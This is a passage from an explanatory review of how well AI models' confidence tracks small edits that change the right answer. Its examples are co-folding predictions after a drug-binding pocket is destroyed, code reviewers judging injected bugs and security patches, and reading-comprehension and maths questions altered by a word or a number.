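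Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence tends to be higher when a protein's shape resembles a structure published before the model's training cut-off. For each of the 200 proteins, they searched those earlier structures for the one with the most similar shape. Among single chains, the ranking score had a correlation of 0.39 with the closeness of that match, but only 0.03 with sequence similarity to the same structure. For complexes, the correlation with the closeness of the match was 0.27.

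They interpret this as a sign that confidence partly measures familiarity instead of accuracy. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because AlphaFold tends to be more accurate on familiar proteins, so a good confidence score would also be higher for them. They also didn't test whether familiarity explains the confidence in mutants of one protein, since they compared different proteins. But that explanation would fit the result for A31P. Dozens of Rop structures with the native shape were available, and they were a good guide to every variant in the table except the one whose fold had changed.

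## Drug-binding predictions after the binding site is removed

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Chemists call the attached molecule a ligand and its exact position a pose. Older docking programs start from a known protein structure, try the ligand in many positions and score each one with approximate physics. Co-folding models predict the shape of the protein and ligand together from only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 are co-folding models.

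On a common test set, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands correctly without being told where the binding site is, compared with 38% for the previous best program. A placement counts as correct if its RMSD (a typical distance between predicted and measured atom positions) is below 2 Å. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) cite these figures in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, then ask whether the models still place ligands correctly when the binding site is destroyed.

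### What the confidence score covers

Co-folding models also calculate pLDDT for the ligand, with one value per atom. Masters and colleagues apply the usual cut-offs of 70 and 90, but note that nobody has settled how to interpret the values for single atoms. The other main score, ipTM, is used here as a measure of the fit between ligand and protein.

Both scores rate the predicted pose. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, point out that structure-prediction models often learn only from positive examples, so their confidence is conditional on the two molecules binding. The models have no output for "does not bind". If an edit stops a ligand from binding, a model can still place the ligand elsewhere on the protein or leave it in the pocket with low confidence. Either result would warn a chemist that something is wrong.

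### Three ways to ruin a pocket

CDK2 is an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP has a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged residues in the pocket hold this tail in place. Masters and colleagues identified 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP. They then replaced all 11 at once, in three different ways:

- With glycine, which has only a hydrogen atom as its side chain. This removes the side-chain contacts that hold ATP, including the positive charges.
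- With phenylalanine, which has a bulky, water-repelling ring. Eleven of these rings should fill the pocket and push out a charged molecule like ATP.
- With dissimilar residues. A small residue such as alanine becomes tryptophan, which is very large, and a positively charged lysine becomes glycine.

For the dissimilar residues, they used a standard measure called the Miyata distance:

d = √[(Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²].

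Here Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between two amino acids, and σ_p and σ_v are the standard deviations of those differences. Replacing lysine with glycine gives a distance of 3.54, and replacing alanine with tryptophan gives 4.23.

All four models put ATP in roughly the right place in the unedited protein, with errors from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. After the change to glycine, all four still predicted the same binding mode. AlphaFold 3's prediction became less precise and Boltz-1's shifted the phosphate tail slightly, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom's moved slightly closer to the original pose.

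Substituting phenylalanine had more effect. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 changed the pose, though it was still biased towards the old pocket, and the other two models left ATP entirely inside it. Several of the predictions contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. With dissimilar residues, ATP again stayed in the pocket, and some atoms overlapped. The new residues did have some effect, since Boltz-1 and Chai-1 both stacked part of ATP neatly against one of the new tryptophans.

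Masters and colleagues tested these proteins in simulations rather than in a laboratory. The simulations move the ligand in and out of the pocket many times and estimate how likely it is to be bound. The estimate was 0.61 for the unedited protein, 0.42 for the glycine version and 0.00 for the phenylalanine and dissimilar versions. The glycine edit is therefore a weak test. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks its way in, so a model that leaves it in the pocket may be right. The other two edits give much better evidence of error. The simulations are only a rough guide, though, because they give a probability of only 0.61 for a complex that certainly exists.

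The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised this complex. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, another enzyme, with an inhibitor in its ATP pocket. None of the models had trained on this structure. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the pose wrong even before any edits, but the other three models predicted almost the same pose before and after every edit. Memorising one complex can't explain this result, but MEK1 belongs to the same large family of enzymes as CDK2, and the models had seen many ATP pockets from that family.

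In the main text, Masters and colleagues describe the models' confidence in words, concluding that the models can produce physically unrealistic structures "with considerable confidence". Lu and Huang also state in their review that mutations meant to repel ATP by reversing the pocket's charge did not substantially reduce confidence.

### The same edits on 285 complexes

Two enzymes are too few to show how common the problem is, so Masters and colleagues applied the three edits to 285 protein–ligand complexes from a standard test set. They used only AlphaFold 3 and took its highest-confidence prediction each time. Among complexes with a confidence above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its measured pose in 78% of cases before any edit. After the edits destroyed the pocket, it still did so in 42 to 52% of cases, depending on the edit.

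The figure fell from 78%, so AlphaFold 3 responds to the pocket to some extent. Some of the surviving poses may be right, especially after the glycine edit. But the share that survived depended little on confidence, so a stricter confidence threshold would not have removed these cases.

The main text doesn't specify whether the confidence above 80 is for the original prediction or the one made after the edit. If it is for the one made after the edit, about half of AlphaFold 3's confident predictions for disrupted pockets show the original pose. If it is for the original prediction, the figures show how often the pose stayed the same but not how often the confidence stayed high.

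Masters and colleagues also tried to identify which complexes are prone to this error. They compared protein families, the number of related training examples, the exposed surface of the pocket, and the ligand's weight and polarity. None of these distinguished the complexes whose predicted pose persisted from the rest.

### Changing the ligand instead

An edit to the ligand can be much smaller. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase through hydrogen bonds from its alcohol groups. The simulations estimated a 0.91 chance of binding for unmodified glucose. Masters and colleagues then added methyl groups (one carbon and three hydrogens each) to the alcohol groups one at a time, which blocks the bonds and makes the molecule bulkier. In a separate test on CDK2, they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. The table gives the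 estimates for the edited molecules.

| Edit | Simulated chance of binding | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One methyl group on glucose | 0.81 | Chai-1 moved it out of the site; the others barely changed the pose |
| Two or more methyl groups | 0.06, then 0.00 | Chai-1 kept it out; AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually; Boltz-1 kept it close to the site |
| ATP with a charge of +1 | 0.00 | All four kept roughly the old pose |
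| ATP with a charge of +3 | 0.00 | AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out; the others hardly moved it |

In simulations by Masters and colleagues, glucose with one methyl group still binds 81% of the time. On that estimate, the three models that barely moved the ligand were right and Chai-1 was oversensitive to the first methyl group, though Masters and colleagues credit it with responding as expected. Chai-1's prediction became the best only at the second methyl group, when binding collapses. Chai-1 was also among the worst at responding to charge, so its success with glucose doesn't show that it has learned in general what makes a ligand bind.

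### Confidence on new complexes

Destroyed pockets are unusual inputs, and a chemist may care more about a model's confidence on real complexes it has not seen. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) collected 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cut-off for *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* Accuracy fell significantly as the complexes became less similar to the training data. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that co-folding is still generally better than docking, but that AlphaFold 3 struggles with novel protein sequences.

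Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, used the same collection to test the confidence scores of seven models. Each model had made 25 predictions per complex. Picking the prediction with the highest ipTM gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random. The difference was small partly because in about three quarters of cases the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong. Where the predictions were mixed, the advantage of picking by ipTM was somewhat larger, at 61.4% against 54.3%.

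The score was more useful for comparing different complexes. Its AUROC for telling correct top predictions from wrong ones averaged 0.757 and ranged from 0.612 to 0.839 depending on the model. In the tenth of cases with the highest ipTM, 92.1% of top predictions were correct, compared with 27.3% in the lowest tenth.

Broster and colleagues had more success with a score based on how closely the model's 25 predictions agree, rather than on the model's own confidence. For each predicted pose, they take the distances to the three most similar poses, cap each distance at 2 Å and divide it by 2 Å. The score is one minus the average of these values. It is 0.9 if every pose has three neighbours at 0.2 Å, and 0 if no pose has a neighbour within 2 Å. The score had an average AUROC of 0.866, and only 5.8% of top predictions were correct in the lowest tenth of scores.

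However, agreement among a model's predictions may not help detect errors when the binding site has been removed. Broster and colleagues warn that the predictions can all converge on the same wrong pose, and they did not test edited proteins. A model that keeps placing ATP in its old position would get a high score for agreement.

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for confidence. The researchers work mostly at Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend using alongside co-folding. They tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large class of receptors that many drugs target. All the complexes came from receptor families outside the training data. The top prediction was within 2.5 Å of the measured pose in only 37% of cases, but when the confidence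 score ipTM was above 0.95, the pose was correct more than 75% of the time.

Boltz made a mistake on GPCRs that resembles its mistake on CDK2. It often placed drugs in the main pocket when they actually bind elsewhere on the receptor. ipTM was consistently below 0.80 for these poses, so a chemist with a strict threshold would have rejected them. Confidence may have worked better here because both the receptor and the drug were unlike those in the training data, whereas in the CDK2 test everything except the 11 edited residues matched a training complex. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

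### Single-residue changes

It is debatable whether replacing a whole pocket counts as a small change. CDK2 has 298 residues, so 11 replacements change less than 4% of the sequence, below the 5% at which Feldman and colleagues began. But all 11 are where ATP binds, and a chemist would regard the result as a different binding site. The test is good evidence that the models rely heavily on the rest of the protein, but it doesn't measure how often they go wrong after the single mutations that make a virus or a tumour resistant to a drug. Adding the second methyl group to glucose is closer to a small change in the ordinary sense, and three of the four models' predictions were slow to change in that test.

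The largest set of measurements on single-residue changes covers proteins that bind to other proteins, and it also comes from a company. In *Overconfident*, Harman and Murakowska compared Boltz-2's confidence with binding measurements made by their company, A-Alpha Bio. They tested whether ipSAE, a confidence score for the contact between two proteins, separated pairs that bind from pairs that don't. Two of their datasets contain small antibodies that each have one mutation in the part that touches the target.

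ipSAE was no better than random selection for antibodies that bind natural proteins, but for those that bind artificial proteins, its average precision was 5.2 times that of random selection. That is close to the 5.5 times it achieved on a more varied set of sequences. Harman and Murakowska suggest that the difference may arise because Boltz-2's training data included structures of the natural pairs but not the artificial proteins. If so, confidence is least sensitive to a mutation when the model was trained on the original complex, as the CDK2 results would also suggest. But the two datasets differ in other ways, and elsewhere in the article they expect confidence to be more reliable for familiar targets.

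Across all their datasets, they found the score most useful for discarding poor candidates. A low score was a fairly good sign that two proteins would not bind, but many pairs with high scores did not bind either. A score for the whole contact may also fail to reflect a local effect, as ipTM did for the T-cell receptors in *Benchmarking TCR–pMHC structure prediction*. Researchers writing for Valence Labs think AlphaFold 3 captures the broad effect of mutations on binding but lacks the atomic detail of physics-based methods. That would explain why its confidence scores can help sort varied candidates but still fail to reflect the effect of changing one residue.

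## Program code with one small bug

Confident predictions about programs are easier to check than those about proteins, because nobody has measured most edited proteins. Changing one operator can break a program, and anyone can find out whether it did by running both versions on the same inputs. The function below adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from 0.

```python
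def add_odd_values(values):
    total = 0
    for i, v in enumerate(values):
        if i % 2 == 0 and v % 2 == 1:
            total += v
    return total
```

Replacing the first `==` with `!=` makes the function use the odd positions instead:

```python
        if i % 2 != 0 and v % 2 == 1:
```

For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the correct function returns 12 and the faulty one returns 1, so a test with this list catches the bug. A test with [2, 4] misses it because both versions return 0. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a bug, while a pass means only that the tests didn't find one.

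When a language model reviews code, the program is part of its input, and it answers a question such as "Is this correct?" Injecting a bug changes the right answer from "yes" to "no", so the two versions form a matched pair in the strict sense. Writing code doesn't give such a pair, because the program is the model's output and its confidence score is about its own work. Most research on confidence in code studies models that write it, and most research on paired programs records the reviewer's answer but not its confidence. The few measurements of a reviewer's confidence on both versions use security patches, not injected bugs.

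### Confidence in passing and failing programs

Spiess and colleagues show that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, was well calibrated when predicting the next token. But when they tested models on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs, the calibration error ranged from 0.09 to 0.73.

Token probabilities could still be useful if they were clearly lower for failing programs. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested this with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Python tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which ask for short functions, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely on external libraries. They averaged the token probabilities in each program.

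Average confidence was usually above 0.90 for passing and failing programs alike. On HumanEval+, it was only 0.007 to 0.012 higher for passing programs, depending on the model. On BigCodeBench, two models had higher average confidence on failing programs than on passing ones, CodeLlama by 0.956 to 0.943 and Qwen2.5-Coder by 0.920 to 0.897.

Like pLDDT averaged over a protein, confidence averaged over a whole program can hide a local change. One token at 0.25 among 99 at 0.95 lowers the average by only 0.007. Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore also averaged the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program. This widened the gap on HumanEval+ to between 0.035 and 0.060, but it increased the reversal on BigCodeBench, where CodeLlama's average for these tokens was 0.730 in failing programs and 0.602 in passing ones.

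More elaborate scores didn't solve the problem. The 17 scores tested on the two sets of short functions included the similarity of repeated attempts and ratings from another model. The best score for each combination of model and task set had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no single score was best for every combination.

Recalibration corrected the average level of confidence but added almost no information about individual programs. CodeLlama solved 6.5% of the BigCodeBench tasks. Recalibration cut its Brier score there from 0.856 to 0.061, which is about the score it would get by assigning every program a 6.5% chance of being correct.

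Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, made two models more confident in programs that failed. OpenCoder's average confidence in failing MBPP+ programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922, while its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct programs above incorrect ones, stayed close to chance. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in failing programs also rose, but its AUROC improved from 0.44 to 0.57. Confidence in wrong programs can therefore change independently of how well a model ranks programs.

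None of these comparisons uses matched pairs. Each model wrote one program per task for the main comparison, so its passing and failing programs belong to different tasks. A score that reflected only task difficulty could still differ between the two groups, and the results don't show what happens to confidence when one operator changes. Rathnasuriya and Yang suggest training future models on passing and failing programs for the same task, which would control for difficulty.

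Stated confidence has similar problems. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) collected 36,000 programs from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. They asked each model how likely its code was to work and how likely it was to be secure. The models were often overconfident, and their confidence was less well calibrated for whether the code worked than for whether it was secure. This study doesn't use matched pairs either.

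### Twenty kinds of injected bug

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) built matched pairs by applying 20 kinds of small edit to the correct solutions supplied with HumanEval and BigCodeBench. Some edits replace an operator, such as `+` with `-` or `and` with `or`. Others change a constant from 5 to 6, use the wrong variable, delete a statement or return nothing. The editing software checked data types first to avoid obvious crashes, such as those caused by putting a minus sign between two pieces of text.

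The researchers then ran every edited program and kept only those that failed the task's tests. This left 27,928 faulty programs for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

A classifier might tell the correct program in each pair from the faulty one by a superficial feature, such as length or variable names. As a control, the researchers had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, rewrite the faulty programs without changing their behaviour. They kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original, which left 9,585 for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval. The control included no rewritten correct programs, so it doesn't show how the classifier would score them.

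The classifier is a linear probe of the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network calculates for each token at each layer. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters processed the programs. For a given layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the correct programs (ā₊) and of the faulty ones (ā₋), then subtracted:

v = ā₊ − ā₋.

The result v is a direction in the space of hidden states. A new program with hidden state h gets the score

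s = (h · v) / ‖v‖,

which is higher the further h lies in the direction of the correct programs. For example, if the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), v would be (2, 0). A program at (2.5, 4) would then score 2.5, and one at (1.2, 4) would score 1.2. The second number has no effect, because it doesn't differ between the two averages.

The probe separated new pairs well. The researchers then tested it on a more practical task, choosing the one correct program from four candidates, where random choice would succeed 25% of the time. The wrong candidates were ordinary failed attempts by language models.

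| Probe trained on | Test | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs | Separate a correct program from its faulty copy | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Injected bugs | Choose from four candidates | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Injected bugs and rewrites | Choose from four candidates | 19.0% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary failed attempts | Choose from four candidates | 56.7% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the probe that separated 83.3% of the pairs did worse than chance at choosing between ordinary candidates. This is probably because subtraction largely cancels out what a program and its faulty copy share, including their algorithm, structure and most of their names, and leaves the effect of a small disturbance in an otherwise correct solution. An ordinary failed attempt may have no such disturbance, because it can be a consistent program that solves the wrong problem. It also differs from the correct program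 in many harmless ways that the probe never learned to ignore.

Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar explanation. Adding the rewrites to the training data hardly changed the results, which supports that explanation because it means a lack of surface variety was probably not the problem. Another part of the gap comes from choosing the wrong layer. When the researchers used ordinary BigCodeBench candidates to choose the layer, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even the best layer gave only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for a probe trained on ordinary failures. The researchers also acknowledge that some injected bugs may not resemble mistakes that people or models make.

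These figures concern hidden states, not confidence. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with confidence scores because their earlier work had found that a similar probe identified correct programs more accurately than token probability or stated confidence. In one example from that work, which uses the same task as the function above, a model wrote a program that went through the odd positions instead of the even ones. The probe scored the correct solution higher than this one, but token probability and stated confidence did not. This is close to testing confidence on a single bug, although the two programs also differ in style.

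### Injected bugs and harmless rewrites

Models that review code often notice injected bugs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 332 correct programs that both models had already judged correct. Each program had two altered copies, one with an injected bug and one with a harmless rewrite, such as a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. The models received a description of what the function should do and judged whether the code did it.

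Both models judged at least 88% of the buggy copies to be wrong, and GPT-4 reached 97% in Python, so they were not excessively invariant on most of these pairs. But they were oversensitive to harmless rewrites. GPT-4 rejected 21% of them in Java and 36% in Python, and GPT-3.5 rejected 46% and 54%. Some of these rejections may be due to chance, because the test used only programs that both models had approved the first time, and they might have judged even the same code differently a second time.

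The harmless rewrites are an important control because a reviewer that rejected every altered program would catch all the bugs without recognising any. GPT-4 did better, rejecting bugged copies far more often than harmless ones. Tests of confidence need the same control, since a fall after an injected bug means little if confidence falls just as far after a harmless rewrite.

Injected bugs may also be unusually easy to notice. In the same study, GPT-4 approved half of the faulty Java programs that language models had written. Its success with injected bugs didn't carry over to ordinary failures, and neither did the probe's.

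Newer models also detect most injected edits. In *STMutants* (2026), Gemini 2.5 detected 94.4% of 108 edits to industrial control programs, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each detected 86.1%. The models were less reliable when a fault had a delayed effect or depended on the program's earlier state. These results don't show how confident the models were when they missed an edit.

Rewriting a program without changing its result can mislead strong models too. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict what a program would return for a given input. They then rewrote the programs in five such ways. Gemini-3 predicted the right output for all 479 original programs in one collection, but for only 68.1% of them after the researchers renamed variables. GPT-5.2 got 98.5% right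 after the same change.

The largest reported drops are harder to interpret. They came from loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two passes of a loop into separate lines after it. GPT-5.2's score fell from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini-3's from 100% to 29.6%. All nine models, weak and strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score. This pattern would be expected if only about 30% of the programs have a loop that can be unrolled and the rest count as failures. These drops of about 70 points may therefore greatly overstate the models' oversensitivity. Gemini-3's drop after renaming is better evidence, because GPT-5.2's score after renaming shows that nearly every program could be renamed.

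### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Security patches provide pairs of functions, one with a real vulnerability and the other with that vulnerability fixed. PrimeVul, a 2024 benchmark, introduced a test on such pairs in which a model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) report that GPT-4 succeeded on 12.94% of PrimeVul's pairs in 2024. The seven newer models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, still scored only 7 to 18%.

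They also tested these models and 61 smaller open ones on 1,000 pairs from several sources. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

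All four models most often flagged both versions as vulnerable. GPT-5.2 still had the highest F1 of the seven newer models, at 0.67. F1 is a standard measure that combines the share of vulnerable functions a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. A program that flagged every function would also score 0.67. As with the X-ray verifiers, the failure shows up in the pairs but not in the standard score.

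A model can get some pairs right by luck. If it flags each function at random with probability p, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p) and both wrong with the same probability. At p = 0.9, it gets both right in 9% of pairs and both wrong in another 9%, flags both versions in 81%, and clears both in 1%. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of pairs with both wrong from the share with both right. For 37 of the 68 models, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 64 of the 68, the two verdicts agreed more often than independent guesses would, so the verdict depended heavily on the code that both versions share.

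The same pattern appears in code from the Linux kernel. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested models on 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched code, and the best accuracy was 52.1%. Each model's accuracy on vulnerable code minus its accuracy on patched code ranged from −85.5 to +94.8 percentage points, because some models cleared almost everything and others flagged almost everything. Further training on vulnerability data changed how often models flagged code but didn't make them better at telling the two versions apart. The "calibration" in the title refers to this shift in answers, and the study is not about confidence scores.

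Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions are a less clean test than injected bugs, because a patch often changes more than one thing and some vulnerabilities aren't visible in the function alone. In one Linux example, a variable could record only whether something was in use, but the program needed to count its users. The code that sets the variable looks valid unless the reader also checks the variable's definition in another file. A reviewer without that file has good reason to give both versions the same verdict, but should have low confidence in it.

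The lack of a description may also partly explain why models do so much worse here than on injected bugs. In the study with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the reviewer was told what the function should do. The best PrimeVul result that Cichoń and Dmitruk cite is 64%, from a system of several AI agents that first works out how the code should behave.

### Confidence on both versions

The most direct evidence about confidence comes from asking a model whether a function is vulnerable and measuring the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no", which is its confidence that the function is vulnerable. This probability should be higher for the vulnerable version of a function than for the version without the vulnerability, even if the model answers "no" to both.

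In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) ran this test on 147 pairs of Python functions with five open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters. The models gave the same written verdict for both versions in 72 to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. The probability of "yes" was higher for the vulnerable version in only 34 to 58% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the models were asked to reason step by step first, this range was 45 to 58%.

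The probability almost always differed between the two versions, so confidence did respond to the patch, but it moved in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one. These results offer little support for Wiryadi's argument that the probability contains information that the written verdict discards. A random number would also differ between the versions and rank about half the pairs correctly.

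Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same with functions in C and C++. For six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, the probability of "yes" ranked 45 to 55% of pairs correctly. A ranking doesn't measure how far the probability moved, so we can't tell from either result how many wrong verdicts a confidence threshold would have caught. Neither study asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The leading commercial models are much larger than the ones in these studies, and the paired tests give only their verdicts.

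Probes of hidden states did better in both studies. Wiryadi trained a probe on four types of vulnerability and tested it on others, where it ranked 61 to 67% of pairs correctly. The probe's advantage over the "yes" probability was clearest with simple prompts. When the models reasoned first, the advantage was statistically significant for only one of the five.

Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes ranked 81 to 82% of pairs correctly for the six models, but length explains part of this. The patched function is longer in 87.5% of their pairs, so always calling the shorter one vulnerable would beat the probes. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, the median across 67 models was 78%, compared with 64% for a baseline using only word frequencies. On 125 pairs where the patch removed code, the median fell to 55%. The probes had therefore learned mainly to detect code that patches tend to add, which is useful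 for many real fixes but is not a general measure of whether a function is safe.

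## Questions edited so that the right answer changes

Changing a name, date or condition in an ordinary question makes a matched pair of questions, and people can check the answers without a laboratory or software tests. Researchers were editing questions this way before chatbots became popular. Some of that older work is still the best evidence on confidence because it recorded the probability a model gave to the same answer on both versions of a question. Most tests of current language models record only whether each answer is right.

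### Reading comprehension

A reading comprehension model answers a question by picking out words from a passage, and similar models answer questions about images. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, estimated how much each word of a question contributed to a model's answer and found that important words often contributed little. One image model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical a building's white bricks were, and gave the same answer when the researchers changed "symmetrical" to "spherical". When they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "tweet", the model repeated 75.6% of its correct answers. But many of the edited questions were nonsense and had no right answer.

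Models can make the same mistake on sensible questions. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, describe a passage in which New York has been the largest American city since the 1790s, but Philadelphia had more people in the 1780s. Changing "1790s" to "1780s" in the question changes the right answer from New York to Philadelphia, and changing "America" to "Canada" makes the question unanswerable from the passage. A model that answers "New York" every time has what they call the over-confidence issue, which they define by the repeated answer rather than the model's probability.

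In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues also measured the probability. Undersensitivity is their word for excessive invariance. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on SQuAD2.0, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then tested it. Some of these questions have no answer in the passage, so the model could also reply that there was none.

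In one passage, Spanish settlers attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. It gave the same answer to "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with 99% probability. The mean squared error over this pair is 0.49, close to the 0.5 that full confidence in both answers would give. The AUROC within the pair is 0 because the wrong answer has the higher probability.

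Welbl and colleagues found such questions with an automatic search:

1. Replace a name in the question with another name that has the same automatic label, such as "person" or "place". In a separate version of the search, replace any word with another of the same part of speech, such as "patronized" with "betrayed".
2. Try up to 256 random replacements, and calculate the model's probability for its original answer to each edited question.
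3. Stop if that probability is higher than it was for the original question. Otherwise, keep the five edited questions with the highest probabilities and make another replacement in each, up to a total of six.

If x is the original question with its passage, x′ the edited version and y the model's original answer, the search succeeds when

P(y | x′) > P(y | x).

With these settings, it needs at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 runs of the model per question.

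Replacing names succeeded for 54.7% of the questions for which BERT had given an answer, and replacing other words succeeded for up to 95%. A much smaller search, with one replacement and 32 candidates, still succeeded for 34% of questions when names were replaced and more than 60% when other words were replaced.

Not every successful edit changed the right answer. One, for example, reworded "annual carriage fees" as "every year carriage fees". Welbl and colleagues inspected samples of the successful edits and judged 84% of the name replacements to be valid, meaning that the new question had a different answer or none in the passage, but only 51% of the other word replacements. On these figures, the search found a valid name replacement for about 46% of the questions.

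Some of BERT's original answers were also wrong, so the edits didn't cause those errors. Among the questions where replacing names succeeded, 56.4% of the original answers exactly matched the right one. If the same share applies to the valid edits, then on about a quarter of all the questions it tried to answer, BERT gave a right answer and repeated it with a higher probability after an edit had made it wrong.

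This figure doesn't show how often an ordinary edit would have the same effect, because the search can go through thousands of edits to find one that does. On the other hand, the search excludes cases where the probability falls slightly, such as from 98% to 97%, although a user would see no warning in those cases either. The probabilities were usually lower than in the Fort Caroline example. For questions where the search succeeded, they averaged 72.9% before the edit and 78.2% after it, compared with 83.8% for questions where it failed. A strict probability threshold would probably have rejected many of the wrong answers, along with many right ones.

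### Training on edited questions

As a defence, Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on edited questions with "no answer" as the correct reply. They either chose the edits at random from the possible replacements or used edits found by the search. Random edits worked better, reducing the search's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, while edits from the search reduced it to 28.3%. When the search used names that were not in the training edits, training on random edits still reduced its success rate from 51.7% to 20.7%.

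BERT's overall score on the standard test didn't change, but its score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on questions with an answer and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on questions without one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from BERT replying "no answer" more often.

Another experiment suggests that the training also taught the model to use more of the question. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages that each contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number. A model can answer a numerical question about such a passage by picking the only number, whatever else the question asks. On test passages with several numbers, adding edited questions to the training raised the smaller BERT's score on numerical questions from 48.0 to 58.9.

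RoBERTa, a later and better model with the same basic design as BERT, was also less vulnerable, even without special training. The search succeeded against it on 34.5% of questions. On 90.7% of those questions, the search also succeeded against BERT, so a second model of the same kind would be a poor check on the first.

### Mathematics problems that need a new method

Current language models have seen many standard problems and their solutions during training, so they can apply a familiar solution to an edited problem where it no longer works. They may also fail because the edited problem is harder. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions, and made two edited versions of each. Both edits are small and change the right answer. The simple edit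 usually changes some numbers and leaves the original method usable, while the hard edit makes that method fail.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The two strongest models lost almost nothing on the simple edits, so they were not just repeating memorised answers. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points on the hard edits, but Huang and colleagues intended those edits to require more difficult mathematics, so memorisation can't explain the whole drop.

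To estimate how many errors memorisation explains, the researchers read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all to hard problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. These percentages are rough because the samples are small.

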